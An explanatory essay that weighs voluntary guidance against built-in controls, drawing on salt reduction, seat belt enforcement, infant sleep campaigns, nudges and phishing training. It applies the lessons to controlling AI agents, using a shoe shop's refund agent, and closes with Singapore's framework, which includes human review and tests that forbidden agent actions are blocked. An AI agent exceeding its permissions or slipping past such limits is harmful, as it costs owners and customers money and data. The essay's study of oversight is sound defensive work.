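The UK's 1.3-gram reduction in salt came from a largely voluntary programme with agreed targets for manufacturers, publicity, and regular measurement of how much salt people ate. In 2011 the government launched a much looser scheme in England, the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies and other organisations signed pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, promised faster progress than legislation, at lower cost. The scheme eventually had 776 partners.

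*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) draws on several years of evaluation to explain why the Deal achieved so little. Industry held 16 of the 21 seats on the group in charge. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, walked out of the alcohol talks before the launch. The resulting pledges favoured informing consumers and avoided measures, such as marketing restrictions, that had better evidence behind them but might have hurt sales.

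Most signatories also promised things they were already doing. The evaluators judged that the deal had probably brought about only 11% of the actions on alcohol, and that it might have encouraged 26% of those on food. For exercise and health at work, the shares were 15% and 7%. One participant said "the pledges we took were ones we were already delivering".

Reporting under the Responsibility Deal was patchy, nobody independent checked it, and companies faced no sanction for breaking a pledge or never signing one. Some food companies told the press that they would prefer regulation, because it would stop competitors from benefiting while others paid the costs. Knai and colleagues also think the deal may have delayed stronger measures, which would be a case of the crowding out that Chater and Loewenstein describe. They had no baseline or comparison group, though, so they based their verdict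 on health on the content of the pledges and what insiders said about them, rather than on a measured effect. The earlier salt programme was also voluntary, but it had targets that someone could check. The deal mostly lacked these, which suggests that its voluntary form was not its only problem.

### The same seat belt law, enforced in two ways

American seat belt laws show how much can depend on enforcement when the duty stays the same. Under primary enforcement, police can stop and ticket a driver just for not wearing a belt. Under secondary enforcement, they can write that ticket only after stopping the car for something else, such as speeding. Drivers must wear a belt in either case, but an unbelted driver in a secondary state who obeys every other rule has little risk of a ticket. In Becker's terms, secondary enforcement lowers the chance of being caught.

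Kazaleh, Meschia and Crandall (2025), in *Motor Vehicle Safety*, cite 2006 survey data in which 86% of drivers wore seat belts in states with primary enforcement and 75.9% did in states with secondary enforcement. States differ in many ways besides their belt laws, so changes within states are more convincing evidence. In states that upgraded from secondary to primary enforcement, belt use rose 14% and fatal injuries fell 8%.

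A simple comparison between states can be badly misleading. *Rural and Urban Differences in Passenger-Vehicle–Occupant Deaths and Seat Belt Use* (Beck, Downs and colleagues, 2017) reports death rates among adult vehicle occupants in 2014.

| Region | Deaths per 100,000, primary enforcement | Deaths per 100,000, secondary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Midwest | 7.5 | 9.6 |
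| West | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| South | 10.9 | 7.0 |

In the South, the death rate was lower under secondary enforcement, but Virginia was the only secondary state, so the comparison is between Virginia and the rest of the region. Death rates also depend heavily on where people drive. In the South, the rate was 6.8 in the most urban counties and 29.2 in the most rural. In the other three regions, death rates were lower under primary enforcement, but the same kinds of difference could be inflating those gaps.

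Policing and publicity can increase seat belt use, but someone still has to fasten the belt on every trip. An airbag works without that cooperation. The federal government required front airbags in new vehicles in 1998, and its road safety agency estimates that they had saved 50,457 lives by 2017. A company rule against large refunds is like a belt law because it works only if the AI agent follows it each time. Giving the agent credentials that cannot issue refunds removes the need for compliance, as an airbag does.

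### What should carry over to software agents

The shoe shop has Goldstein's problem. "No wrongful refunds" is a poor rule for a guard because the guard lacks access to every fact that makes a refund wrongful. "No refund above $50 or after 30 days" is easy to check and catches many of the same cases. A guard can also check every refund before it is issued, at almost no cost, whereas health department inspectors hoped to visit each restaurant once a year. A shop that reads its agent's log only when a customer complains is relying on something like secondary enforcement.

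Argentina's experience is relevant when the owner sets the refund limit. If the shop's agent rarely pays out more than $60, a $500 limit per refund won't affect ordinary mistakes, though it would still cap the loss from a very large one. A $10 limit would send nearly every customer to a human, and the staff might start looking for ways around it.

Trans fat was unusually easy to ban because it had no health benefit, cheap substitutes existed, and, as Silver remarked, nobody asks for it at dinner. An agent's permissions are more like salt. The shop wants its agent to pay some refunds, just as bread needs some salt, so sensible limits will differ from task to task and people will argue over them. Fraudsters also adapt to controls, unlike cooking oil. When Polish food makers replaced one fat with another, researchers could see the change on the labels, but fraudsters hide their methods. We therefore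 can't use the fall from 50% to under 2% in New York to estimate how many bad refunds a guard would stop.

Who has to do the work may matter more for agents than it did for food. Hayre, Canning and colleagues (2026), in *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries*, examined 35 systematic reviews and found that measures requiring little effort from individuals narrowed health gaps most consistently, while education could widen them unless it was tailored to disadvantaged groups. By analogy, a cap built in by the payment company would protect a two-person shop just as well as a chain with its own security team. A law requiring every shop to build its own guard would be equally binding, but small shops could find it harder to comply than large ones, just as small food companies seem to have found it harder to reformulate their products.

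## When have campaigns changed behaviour without enforcement?

The best evidence for norm campaigns comes from advice on how to put babies to bed. Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the death of a baby under one year old that remains unexplained after an autopsy, an examination of the scene and a review of the medical history. After researchers linked SIDS to sleeping face down, most rich countries ran campaigns against that position. In the United States, the American Academy of Pediatrics issued its advice in 1992, and the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development launched the Back to Sleep campaign in 1994. The advice at first allowed babies to sleep on their backs or sides, but later recommended only the back because babies on their sides were more likely to roll onto their stomachs.

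A telephone survey of about 1,000 caregivers a year tracked the response, and the share of babies who usually slept on their backs rose from 17% in 1993 to 72% in 2007 (Müller-Nordhorn, Schneider and colleagues, 2020, *International time trends in sudden unexpected infant death, 1969–2012*). Nobody inspected cots or fined parents. By comparison, the share of restaurants using trans fat stayed at about half after New York's letters to them.

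Deaths fell too. NICHD's *Study Links Factors to Choice of Infant Sleep Position* puts the drop in the American SIDS rate at more than 50%. Wilders (2012), in *Cardiac Ion Channelopathies and the Sudden Infant Death Syndrome*, reports that the rate in England and Wales, where the campaign began in 1991, fell from 1.7 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 0.41 in 2000. The same paper reports that the Dutch rate fell from 1.1 in 1986, the year before the campaign began there, to a steady 0.1 in the 2000s.

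American back-sleeping levelled off after 2001, and *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found no significant change between 2016 and 2022. Other risky habits are more common. Using state surveys from 2015, *Vital Signs* (Bombard, Kortsmit and colleagues, 2018) found that 21.6% of mothers usually put the baby down on its side or stomach, 38.5% used soft bedding such as thick blankets or bumper pads, and 61.4% shared a bed with the baby at least occasionally. *Characteristics of Sudden Unexpected Infant Deaths* (Erck Lambert, Parks and colleagues) examined 4,861 deaths from 2020 to 2024 and found unsafe sleeping arrangements in at least 73%. Many babies who survive sleep the same way, so this figure doesn't show how many deaths safer arrangements would have prevented.

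A norm can also weaken over time. *Renewed Attention Needed for Prevention of Sudden Unexpected Death in Infancy* reports that back-sleeping among infants in the Netherlands fell from 92% in 2010/11 to about 83% in 2017. In 2025 the Trump administration cut the federal team behind the American campaign, now called Safe to Sleep, as Michigan Public reported in *Trump cuts baby 'Safe to Sleep' team. Here's what parents should know*.

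### How much of the fall in deaths was due to the advice?

Officials record an infant death as SIDS when an investigation finds no other cause, so the SIDS rate depends on how they label deaths. *Assigning cause for sudden unexpected infant death* (Hunt, Darnall and colleagues, 2015) describes how medical examiners grew reluctant to write "SIDS" and turned to "accidental suffocation" or "unknown cause", mainly after 2001. Counting all of these deaths together avoids most of the problem. By that measure, the American rate fell 39%, from 154.6 per 100,000 births in 1990 to 93.9 in 1999. It has hardly improved since. The rate was 92.6 in 2015, 100.9 in 2022 and 93.6 in 2024, according to CDC's *Trends in SUID Rates by Cause of Death, 1990–2024* (2024). Relabelling therefore explains much of the later decline in SIDS, but not the large drop in the 1990s.

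The timing makes it harder to credit the campaigns with the whole decline. Lisonkova, Hutcheon and Joseph (2012) point out in *Sudden infant death syndrome* that SIDS began to fall in the United States in 1989 and in the United Kingdom in 1988, several years before either campaign. Only 17% of American babies slept on their backs in 1993, so back-sleeping can explain little of the earliest decline, although some parents may already have moved their babies from stomach to side.

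Other things were changing as well. Vaccination against whooping cough, which had fallen after a scare about side effects, recovered in several countries in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and vaccinated babies have a lower risk of SIDS. Fewer mothers smoked. *Temporal trends in sudden infant death syndrome in Canada* adds that breastfeeding, which protects babies, became much more common in Canada. Deaths from other causes among infants older than one month were also falling.

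Müller-Nordhorn and colleagues compared sudden infant deaths in 29 countries. In two groups of mostly Western countries, deaths peaked in the 1980s and roughly halved between 1990 and 1995, from 2.1 to 1.1 per 1,000 births in one group and from 1.3 to 0.6 in the other. Italy, Spain and Japan never had such a peak. Japan fits the theory about sleep position, since 89% of its babies slept on their backs in the late 1990s. Denmark fits it less well, because only 33% of its babies did, yet it belongs to a group where deaths roughly halved.

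Slow trends such as the decline in smoking are unlikely to have halved deaths in five years across so many countries. The campaigns probably saved many lives, but nobody can say what share of the 39% they account for. The evidence that they changed parents' behaviour is much stronger.

### Why parents listened

To follow the advice, parents only had to turn the baby over, which cost nothing. They have been slower to follow the rest of the guidance, which is more demanding. A separate cot costs money, and sharing a bed can make night feeds easier. In the 2015 surveys, 63.8% of mothers who breastfed shared a bed with the baby, compared with 56.9% of mothers who did not breastfeed.

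Parents also had a very strong motive. In 1990, about one American baby in 650 died suddenly and unexpectedly. The risk was small, but parents were deciding how their own baby slept.

Doctors and nurses delivered the message, and their advice influenced parents. Colson, Rybin and colleagues (2009), in *Trends and factors associated with infant sleeping position*, found that worries about comfort, worries about choking, and medical advice almost entirely explained parents' choices in 2003–2007. Yet only 53.6% of caregivers in those years said a doctor had told them to place infants only on their backs. In a later survey that Bombard and colleagues cite, 25% of caregivers had received incorrect advice on safe sleep from health professionals and 20% had received none. Better delivery seems to help. In a randomised trial, mothers who received frequent emails or texts with short videos for 60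 days followed safe sleep advice more often.

The Back to Sleep campaign mostly had to overcome mistaken beliefs, such as the fear that a baby on its back would choke. A doctor can correct such a belief in a few minutes. Nobody made money from babies sleeping face down, whereas the food companies in England's Responsibility Deal had sales to protect.

These four conditions are an explanation after the fact, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. But they help explain why bed sharing was harder to change than sleep position.

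### Would the same conditions hold for agents?

Some safety measures for AI agents are as simple as putting a baby to sleep on its back. The shoe shop's owner can set a daily refund cap in a few minutes and only has to do it once, whereas parents have to act every night. But "deploy agents responsibly" covers permissions, testing, logs and staff training rather than a single action, so a busy owner may understandably not know where to start.

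Her motive depends on who bears the loss. She pays for a wrongful refund herself, but if the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the customer suffers most. The employee who uses the agent may lose nothing in either case, and broad permissions make work easier. Developers also have a competing interest, because they sell agents on how much they can do, and a cautious setting may make their product look worse than a competitor's.

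The owner probably has no equivalent of a family doctor either. OpenAI's guide gives sensible advice about limiting access, but OpenAI also sells agents. A payment company or an accountant might be a better messenger, especially for a single instruction such as setting a spending cap before connecting an agent to money. A campaign like that has a fair chance of working with owners who would bear the loss, but a much poorer chance with developers who would have to give up sales.

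### The dispute over nudges

Back to Sleep is a single campaign, famous because it worked. Researchers estimate what gentle measures usually achieve by pooling many studies in a meta-analysis. Mertens and colleagues did this for nudges, which change how people encounter a choice without removing any option or changing its cost much. They reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would place the average person in the nudged group at about the 67th percentile of the comparison group.

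Publication bias makes the average of published results too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. A sign of this bias is that small studies report systematically larger effects than large ones. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several statistical models of the bias and gives more weight to those that fit best. The average effect fell to 0.04.

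For nudges that supply information, the estimated average effect fell to 0.00, and the data were about 34 times as likely if such nudges had no average effect as if they had one. For "structure" nudges, which rearrange the options and include defaults, the estimate was 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether there was an average effect. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong for these nudges. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the overall average was 0.11, with weak evidence of a real effect.

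Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections for publication bias and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. But they object to relying on the average at all. If the bias is severe, 95% of the underlying effects would lie within 1.00 of an average of 0.08, so some nudges could help a great deal while others did nothing or backfired. They add that much of this spread may come from publication bias, and that researchers have barely identified the conditions under which nudges work.

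On the same scale, the rise in back-sleeping from 17% to 72% comes to about 1.4. This figure compares rates before and after, over 14 years and without a control group, so it isn't directly comparable with a trial result. Still, a near-zero average effect for information is compatible with an occasional very large success. Someone planning a campaign on agent safety should expect little from a typical leaflet and check whether the conditions resemble those of the rare success.

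Szaszi and colleagues make an exception for defaults, which they think can have large and consistent effects. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared defaults with information across 184 randomised field trials that measured actual behaviour.

| Measure | Trials | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 14 | 0.58 | 0.17 to 1.00 |
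| Informational message | 11 | 0.35 | 0.11 to 0.60 |
| Reminder | 28 | 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.23 |
| Message about what others do | 24 | 0.16 | −0.02 to 0.35 |
| Making people choose explicitly | 4 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.24 |

Defaults have a larger average effect than information, but the intervals overlap, and the averages in the table are not corrected for publication bias. One correction reduces the average for all 184 trials from 0.28 to roughly zero, while another raises it to 0.33. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, because earlier meta-analyses also ranked defaults highest and because a default, unlike a reminder, affects people who do nothing.

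A developer who ships an agent in drafts-only mode therefore probably protects more shops than one who ships it with full refund powers and a warning. Many owners will also leave a permissive default unchanged. The last row of the table gives little reason to expect much from an explicit question during setup ("Should this agent be able to issue refunds?").

### Publicity with police behind it

Some campaigns advertise enforcement. In Click It or Ticket, which the US road safety agency promotes, national and local publicity warns drivers that police are about to ticket people not wearing seat belts. Police then do so for about two weeks in late May. An early version in Elmira, New York, raised belt use to 80%, which was remarkable for the 1980s.

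*Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes in Upstate and Long Island New York* (Pressley, Puri and He, 2023) covers 5,199 people in fatal crashes in New York State, outside New York City, between 2014 and 2017. The share of these people who died was 40.9% from January until the campaign began each year, 32.9% from the start of ticketing to the end of August, and 37.1% from September to December. After adjustment for factors such as speeding, alcohol and the type of vehicle, the risk of death was 30% lower in the campaign period than before it (95% confidence interval 10% to 40%).

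More tickets did not reliably mean fewer deaths. Mortality was 43.6% in the counties that increased belt tickets least, 34.8% in the middle group and 39.9% in the counties that increased them most. During the campaign, mortality was also lower among people who were not wearing belts, and fewer of the fatal crashes involved speeding or alcohol. Pressley and colleagues conclude that the campaign made people drive more carefully in general. That is plausible, since drivers who expect to meet police have reason to slow down as well as buckle up. But part of the improvement could be seasonal, because the campaign ran in summer, when days are longer and traffic is different, and the study had no comparison area without a campaign.

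Even if the whole effect is real, it cannot be credited to publicity or ticketing alone. In practice, the deterrence Becker described depends on how likely drivers think they are to get caught. Advertising raises that estimate among people who never meet a patrol, but drivers would presumably learn to ignore the warnings if no tickets followed. Ticketing without publicity mainly affects drivers who get stopped and the people those drivers tell. The New York study cannot separate the two effects, because publicity and ticketing ran together every year. The combination is also not a structural control, since a driver can still set off without a seat belt.

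A payment company could try the same thing with shops. It might announce that in June it will check for shops running refund agents without a cap and suspend any it finds. Owners who had ignored years of advice might set a cap before then. For the effect to last, the company would have to repeat the checks or build the cap into its own system.

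## What has reduced security breaches: training people or changing the system?

Computer security is a closer parallel to AI agents than salt or seat belts are, because attackers look for a way around every defence. One of their main methods is phishing, in which they send a message posing as a bank, an employer or a parcel firm to get the reader to click a link, open a file or type in a password. Employers have responded with something close to a norm campaign. Many require a yearly security course, and many also send staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks, a method called embedded training.

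### Ten fake emails in San Diego

UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, tested embedded training in a randomised trial. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses the results, which cover more than 19,500 employees over eight months in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned staff to five groups of roughly 3,950 and sent every employee one fake phishing email a month from a set of ten. In four groups, employees who clicked got a lesson, which was either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and either generic or tailored to the email that had fooled them. In the fifth, they saw an error page that did not mention phishing.

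Staff in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average than untrained staff. Adjusted for the email, the month and each person's earlier clicks, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on an email about resetting an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to clicks on the vacation email. The rate was 31.0% in the untrained group and ranged from 29.9% to 32.0% across the trained groups. By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

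A 1.7-point reduction helps an employer very little, because one click may be all an attacker needs. Averaged across the ten emails, 13.8% of untrained staff and 12.0% of trained staff clicked. In an office of 20 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95% without training and 92% with it.

The yearly course showed no benefit either. Everyone had to take it, so Ho and colleagues had no untrained group and instead compared employees by how recently they had taken it. If the course taught skills that fade, those who had just finished it should have clicked less. They found no significant link between time since the course and clicking, and employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. This method would miss a benefit that never faded, though earlier research suggests that people forget most of what they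 learn in such courses within months.

### Who finishes the lesson?

Over half of the embedded lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on later phishing emails than people who had received one without finishing it. The exercise may not have caused this difference, because the hospital did not randomise who finished. People who finish a security exercise during a working day are probably conscientious, and may already have been more careful with email.

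Ho and colleagues counter that if careful people simply tend to finish things, those who finished the static page of tips should have done better too, and they didn't. This is a reasonable point, but people could finish the static page by scrolling down to a button, whereas they had to answer every question to finish the interactive exercise. Staff finished 33% of the generic static lessons and 16% of the generic interactive ones, so those who finished the interactive exercise may have been a more careful minority. Ho and colleagues leave the question open.

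Training can also look harmful because of who receives it. People had 18.5% higher odds of clicking later for each additional static lesson they had completed, but only people who keep clicking can collect several lessons. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with data from 17 campaigns at a large research university. Staff who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for staff who had not clicked, even though only the clickers had seen a lesson. The paper estimates that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of the next click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Lasting differences between people, such as technical skill or pressure at work, help explain the rest of the gap. Because every clicker saw a lesson, these data cannot show whether a lesson is better than none.

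### Do other workplaces agree?

An earlier field study from ETH Zurich, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), was even less favourable to training. It followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Half of them saw a training page whenever they fell for a fake email, though they did not have to read it. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, while the other half took 2,155. One reason may be that the page falsely reassured people. Of the survey respondents who remembered it, 43% said it had made them feel safe, but only 151 employees completed the survey.

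A later experiment at the same university found more benefit from training. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three fake emails to each of 4,554 employees over six weeks. Among people who fell for at least one, 7.9% of the untrained group (about ten people) submitted their login details all three times, compared with 0.7% (about one person) of the group that got a lesson. But other employees got no lesson, only an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. They did about as well on this measure and clicked on fewer links. Lain and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from the reminder rather than the lesson's content, since few employees read the lesson.

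The effect of reminders fades, however. Cybersecurity Dive reviewed more than a dozen studies, including one in which people were still better at spotting phishing four months after training but had lost the improvement by six months.

One way to deal with staff who skip lessons is to make the lessons compulsory. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,300 employees of 20 related companies, where anyone who fell for a fake email had to finish a short module before going back to work. Within six months, staff fell for the emails half as often. But the study had no untrained group, and individual emails fooled anywhere from 0% to 36% of recipients, so a run of less convincing emails could have produced the same fall. After experiments with about 5,000 employees at an Israeli institution, researchers at Tel Aviv University concluded that simulated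 phishing works, but Ho and colleagues raise a similar objection to those experiments.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, did have a control group. Their trial covered 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm and tested compulsory training, given either as video lectures or as lectures plus interactive exercises. Neither kind significantly changed how many people clicked on a fake email or reported it. The title is too confident, though, because the control group was small. The firm needed most of its staff to train on schedule, so only 462 people went untrained. For a group that size, a click rate of 10% has a margin of error of nearly three points either way, and the trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as San Diego's. Small samples can also exaggerate a benefit. Rozema and Davis's earlier poster, *Does Phishing Training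 Work?* (2025), used an early sample of about 4,000 and reported that interactive training increased reporting by 37%, which the full trial did not confirm.

The measured benefit of cybersecurity training depends on which outcome researchers measure. In *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, a meta-analysis of 69 studies, Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) found an average benefit of 0.75 standard deviations. The benefit was 1.02 for knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour, and 0.36 for behaviour itself, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. They call this "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour", but the interval is consistent with either no benefit or a large one. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* adds that 48 of the studies measured predictors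 and 33 measured behaviour, and that some of the 33 relied on participants' own reports of what they did.

Many favourable results for training still come from quizzes. In *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), a small pilot, people who took customised lessons scored 93 on average, against 85 for a commercial course and 82 for no training. The customised group had 18 members. Quiz takers also already know to look for phishing, while a busy employee may know just as much and still click on a phishing link.

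### Warnings and permission screens

A warning can appear at the moment people decide whether to click, when they are least likely to remember earlier training. In the 15-month ETH study, a short banner above each fake email warned some employees that it looked suspicious. They clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 in the group without banners. A longer banner that listed the reasons for suspicion did no better than the short one. The test favoured the banners because every fake email in those groups carried one. A real filter misses some attacks and flags some legitimate mail, and people who see many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

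Browser warnings have a similar record. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million Chrome and Firefox warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing sites, and a quarter of Chrome's. But they ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings that a connection might not be secure, compared with a third of Firefox's. Felt and other colleagues later redesigned the Chrome warning to make the safe choice more prominent, and reported in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) that nearly 30% more users chose it. The new layout changed users' behaviour even though, by the researchers' own account, the redesign failed in its other aim of helping people understand the warning.

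Permission screens on phones did worse. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others in a laboratory. In both studies, only 17% paid attention to the list of permissions when they installed an app, and 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. At the time, users had to accept the whole list or give up the app. From 2015, Android asked about sensitive permissions one at a time, while the app was running. For *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs* (2017), Bonné and colleagues followed 157 users for six weeks and found that they accepted 84% of requests.

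A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since a map app, for example, needs the phone's location. The newer design also gives attentive users a structural control, because Android enforces their refusals whatever the app does. Approval prompts for AI agents offer the same kind of choice, though often far more frequently.

### When ignoring advice makes sense

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice, and that experts were wrong to call them lazy. Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. The experts who write the advice don't lose that time themselves, so they have little reason to keep it short.

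Herley's best-known example is the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. If 180 million American adults each spent one minute a day on this, and their time was worth $14.50 an hour (then twice the minimum wage), the advice would cost about $16 billion a year. He put direct phishing losses at around $60 million a year, so the advice would cost more than 200 times as much as those losses, even if it prevented all of them.

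The figures are old, and phishing now leads to far more expensive attacks, such as ransomware. The calculation also fits a private individual better than an employee. A nurse who closes a training page after ten seconds saves her own time, while the hospital and its patients bear most of the risk. Her choice may be rational for her but bad for everyone else, which is an argument for a control that doesn't depend on what she chooses.

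Herley's test applies to controls too. If logging in takes everyone an extra ten seconds, that time has to be counted, just like a minute spent reading web addresses. His argument favours measures that take little effort or need doing only once. By that standard, the shoe shop's owner can reasonably decline to read every refund her agent makes, but she should still set a daily cap.

### Two-step verification

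Two-step verification requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone. For years Google only encouraged people to use it, and in 2018 one of its engineers said that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. In 2021 Google began turning it on for people who had not asked for it. By early 2022 it had done so for more than 150 million people and had made it compulsory for over 2 million YouTube creators, according to Google's *Making you safer with 2SV*. Google reported a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among those users.

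It isn't clear what Google compared the enrolled accounts with. Its own wording suggests it compared the same users before and after enrollment, but 9to5Google quotes the company as saying "compared to those not enrolled". The second comparison would have the same weakness as the 19% figure from San Diego, because Google started with accounts that already had backup details such as a recovery phone number, and their owners may have been more careful than average. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* notes that Google did not disclose how many accounts attackers had compromised.

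There is still good reason to expect a large effect, because a stolen password is no longer enough to log in. In 2019 Google reported that a code sent by text message had blocked all automated attacks in its data, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Criminals can get around this protection by setting up a fake login page that collects both the password and the code, then using them before the code expires.

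GitHub, where millions of programmers store and share code, went further than a default and required two-step verification for people who contribute code. *Software security starts with the developer*, published by GitHub, reports that in 2022 only about 16.5% of GitHub's active users had it, as did 6.44% of users of npm, GitHub's registry of ready-made code packages. The requirement took effect in March 2023, starting with small groups. Tech Newsday's *GitHub requires two-factor authentication for all developers* (2023) describes a 45-day deadline and reminders that users could put off for up to a week.

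Computer Weekly's *Mandatory MFA pays off for GitHub and OSS community* reports that a year later, 95% of the contributors who had received the requirement had complied, and adoption among all active contributors had risen by 54%. Support requests went down, according to IT Brew's *GitHub convinced 95% of code contributors to opt into 2FA* (2024). These figures measure uptake, not the reduction in account takeovers.

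Other registries made similar rules. PyPI, the registry for Python packages, required two-step verification from the start of 2024. Attackers then targeted the second step. In September 2025, someone posing as npm's support staff emailed the maintainer of several popular packages and asked them to update the account's two-step details. The maintainer entered a password and a one-time code on a fake site. The attacker used them to publish malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. GitHub responded by planning to phase out one-time codes on npm in favour of methods that resist phishing.

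A hardware security key works only with the genuine web address, so a fake site gets nothing useful even if the user is fooled. Entering a code also counts as two-step verification, but the user still has to notice that the site is fake.

### Microsoft takes away a button

Macros are small programs inside Office documents. Companies use them to automate routine work, and for years criminals used them to install malware. Office had long blocked macros by default, but it showed a yellow bar with a button marked "Enable Content", so attackers wrote instructions in the document telling people to click it.

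In 2022 Microsoft replaced the button with a red notice for files that came from the internet. It began rolling out the change in April, reversed it in July after customers complained, and resumed it later that month. A single click is no longer enough to unblock a file, though users can still do so through its properties unless their employer has prevented this.

The security company Proofpoint reported in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Most of that period came before the block reached users, but Microsoft had already announced its plans and was also disabling an older type of macro, so attackers seem to have moved early. Over the same months, campaigns using other kinds of file, such as disk images and Windows shortcuts, rose by nearly 175%. Some of these files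 could carry a macro past the block, because Windows did not always mark the documents inside a disk image as coming from the internet. Microsoft later fixed this, and by early 2023 criminals were hiding malware in files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program.

Proofpoint counted campaigns rather than victims, so its figures don't measure how many break-ins the change prevented. Giving up macros probably made attacks somewhat harder, since attackers had preferred them for years, but some of the apparent gain was only attackers switching to other methods.

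### Is this a fair comparison?

The trials of training measured clicks on fake emails, while Google counted compromised accounts, so the 9.5% reduction in the odds of clicking can't be compared directly with the 50% reduction in compromised accounts. The training results also come from better research. Google's figure has no published control group, so it calls for as much caution as Tóth and colleagues' halving, which has the same weakness. Ho and colleagues suggest that hospitals would get more for their money from security keys, or from password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, but their trial did not test either.

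Training also has to deal with the attacks that other defences miss. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and its filter blocks half of them. Even if the filter were 99.9% effective, roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails could get through. For the trial, the hospital had to set its mail system to let the fake emails in. In each of two months, a mistake in these settings left one group unexposed because the system quarantined nearly all of the fake emails. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues report the same problem during preparations for a trial at a Norwegian hospital. Fake emails from a training company's library are probably easier to filter than a new attack, but the trials still measured what training adds after the filter has blocked most attacks.

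Each control stops only certain attacks. Two-step verification does not stop a clerk from paying a forged invoice from her own account, and blocking macros does not stop a phone call from someone claiming to be the boss. Good judgement could in principle help against all of these, but the San Diego lessons made little difference even to phishing, which they specifically covered, so it would be optimistic to expect more from them against attacks they did not cover. For stolen passwords, the case for changing the system is stronger, even if the true effect is well below Google's 50%.

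People may be more useful for reporting attacks. In the 15-month ETH study, employees kept reporting suspicious emails at a steady rate, and their reports could reveal a new campaign within minutes of its launch. Rozema and Davis found that in 36% to 55% of the combinations of fake email and training group, somebody reported the email before anybody else clicked on it. Training did not improve that figure, but a report button lets the security team use these early reports to remove the email from every other inbox.

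The shoe shop could divide the work in the same way. Its daily cap limits losses but doesn't detect when six customers send the same photograph of a broken heel. An employee might notice, and one employee is enough if she can pause the agent's refunds with one click.

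## Do organisations follow voluntary guidance on AI agents?

Most official advice on deploying AI agents is voluntary. Its publishers hope that companies will adopt it to avoid losing money or data, much as New York's health department hoped in 2005 that restaurants would give up trans fat. The advice has one advantage over phishing training, which had to improve thousands of separate decisions by busy hospital staff. Guidance on agents mainly addresses the few people who set an agent up, and much of it recommends structural controls, which keep working when those people are busy.

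### What the guidance asks deployers to do

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026) describes IMDA's framework as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents. IMDA has since revised the framework with feedback from more than 60 companies. It released version 1.5 in May 2026 and an update in June.

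IMDA wants a company to assess the risk before it deploys an agent, and to restrict the agent's tools and access to match. The company should also name the people responsible, choose which actions need approval, and tell users what the agent can do. Before launch, staff should attempt forbidden actions to check that the restrictions hold. After launch, they should track how often human reviewers overrule the agent and how long each review takes, because a reviewer who approves everything within seconds probably isn't reading the requests.

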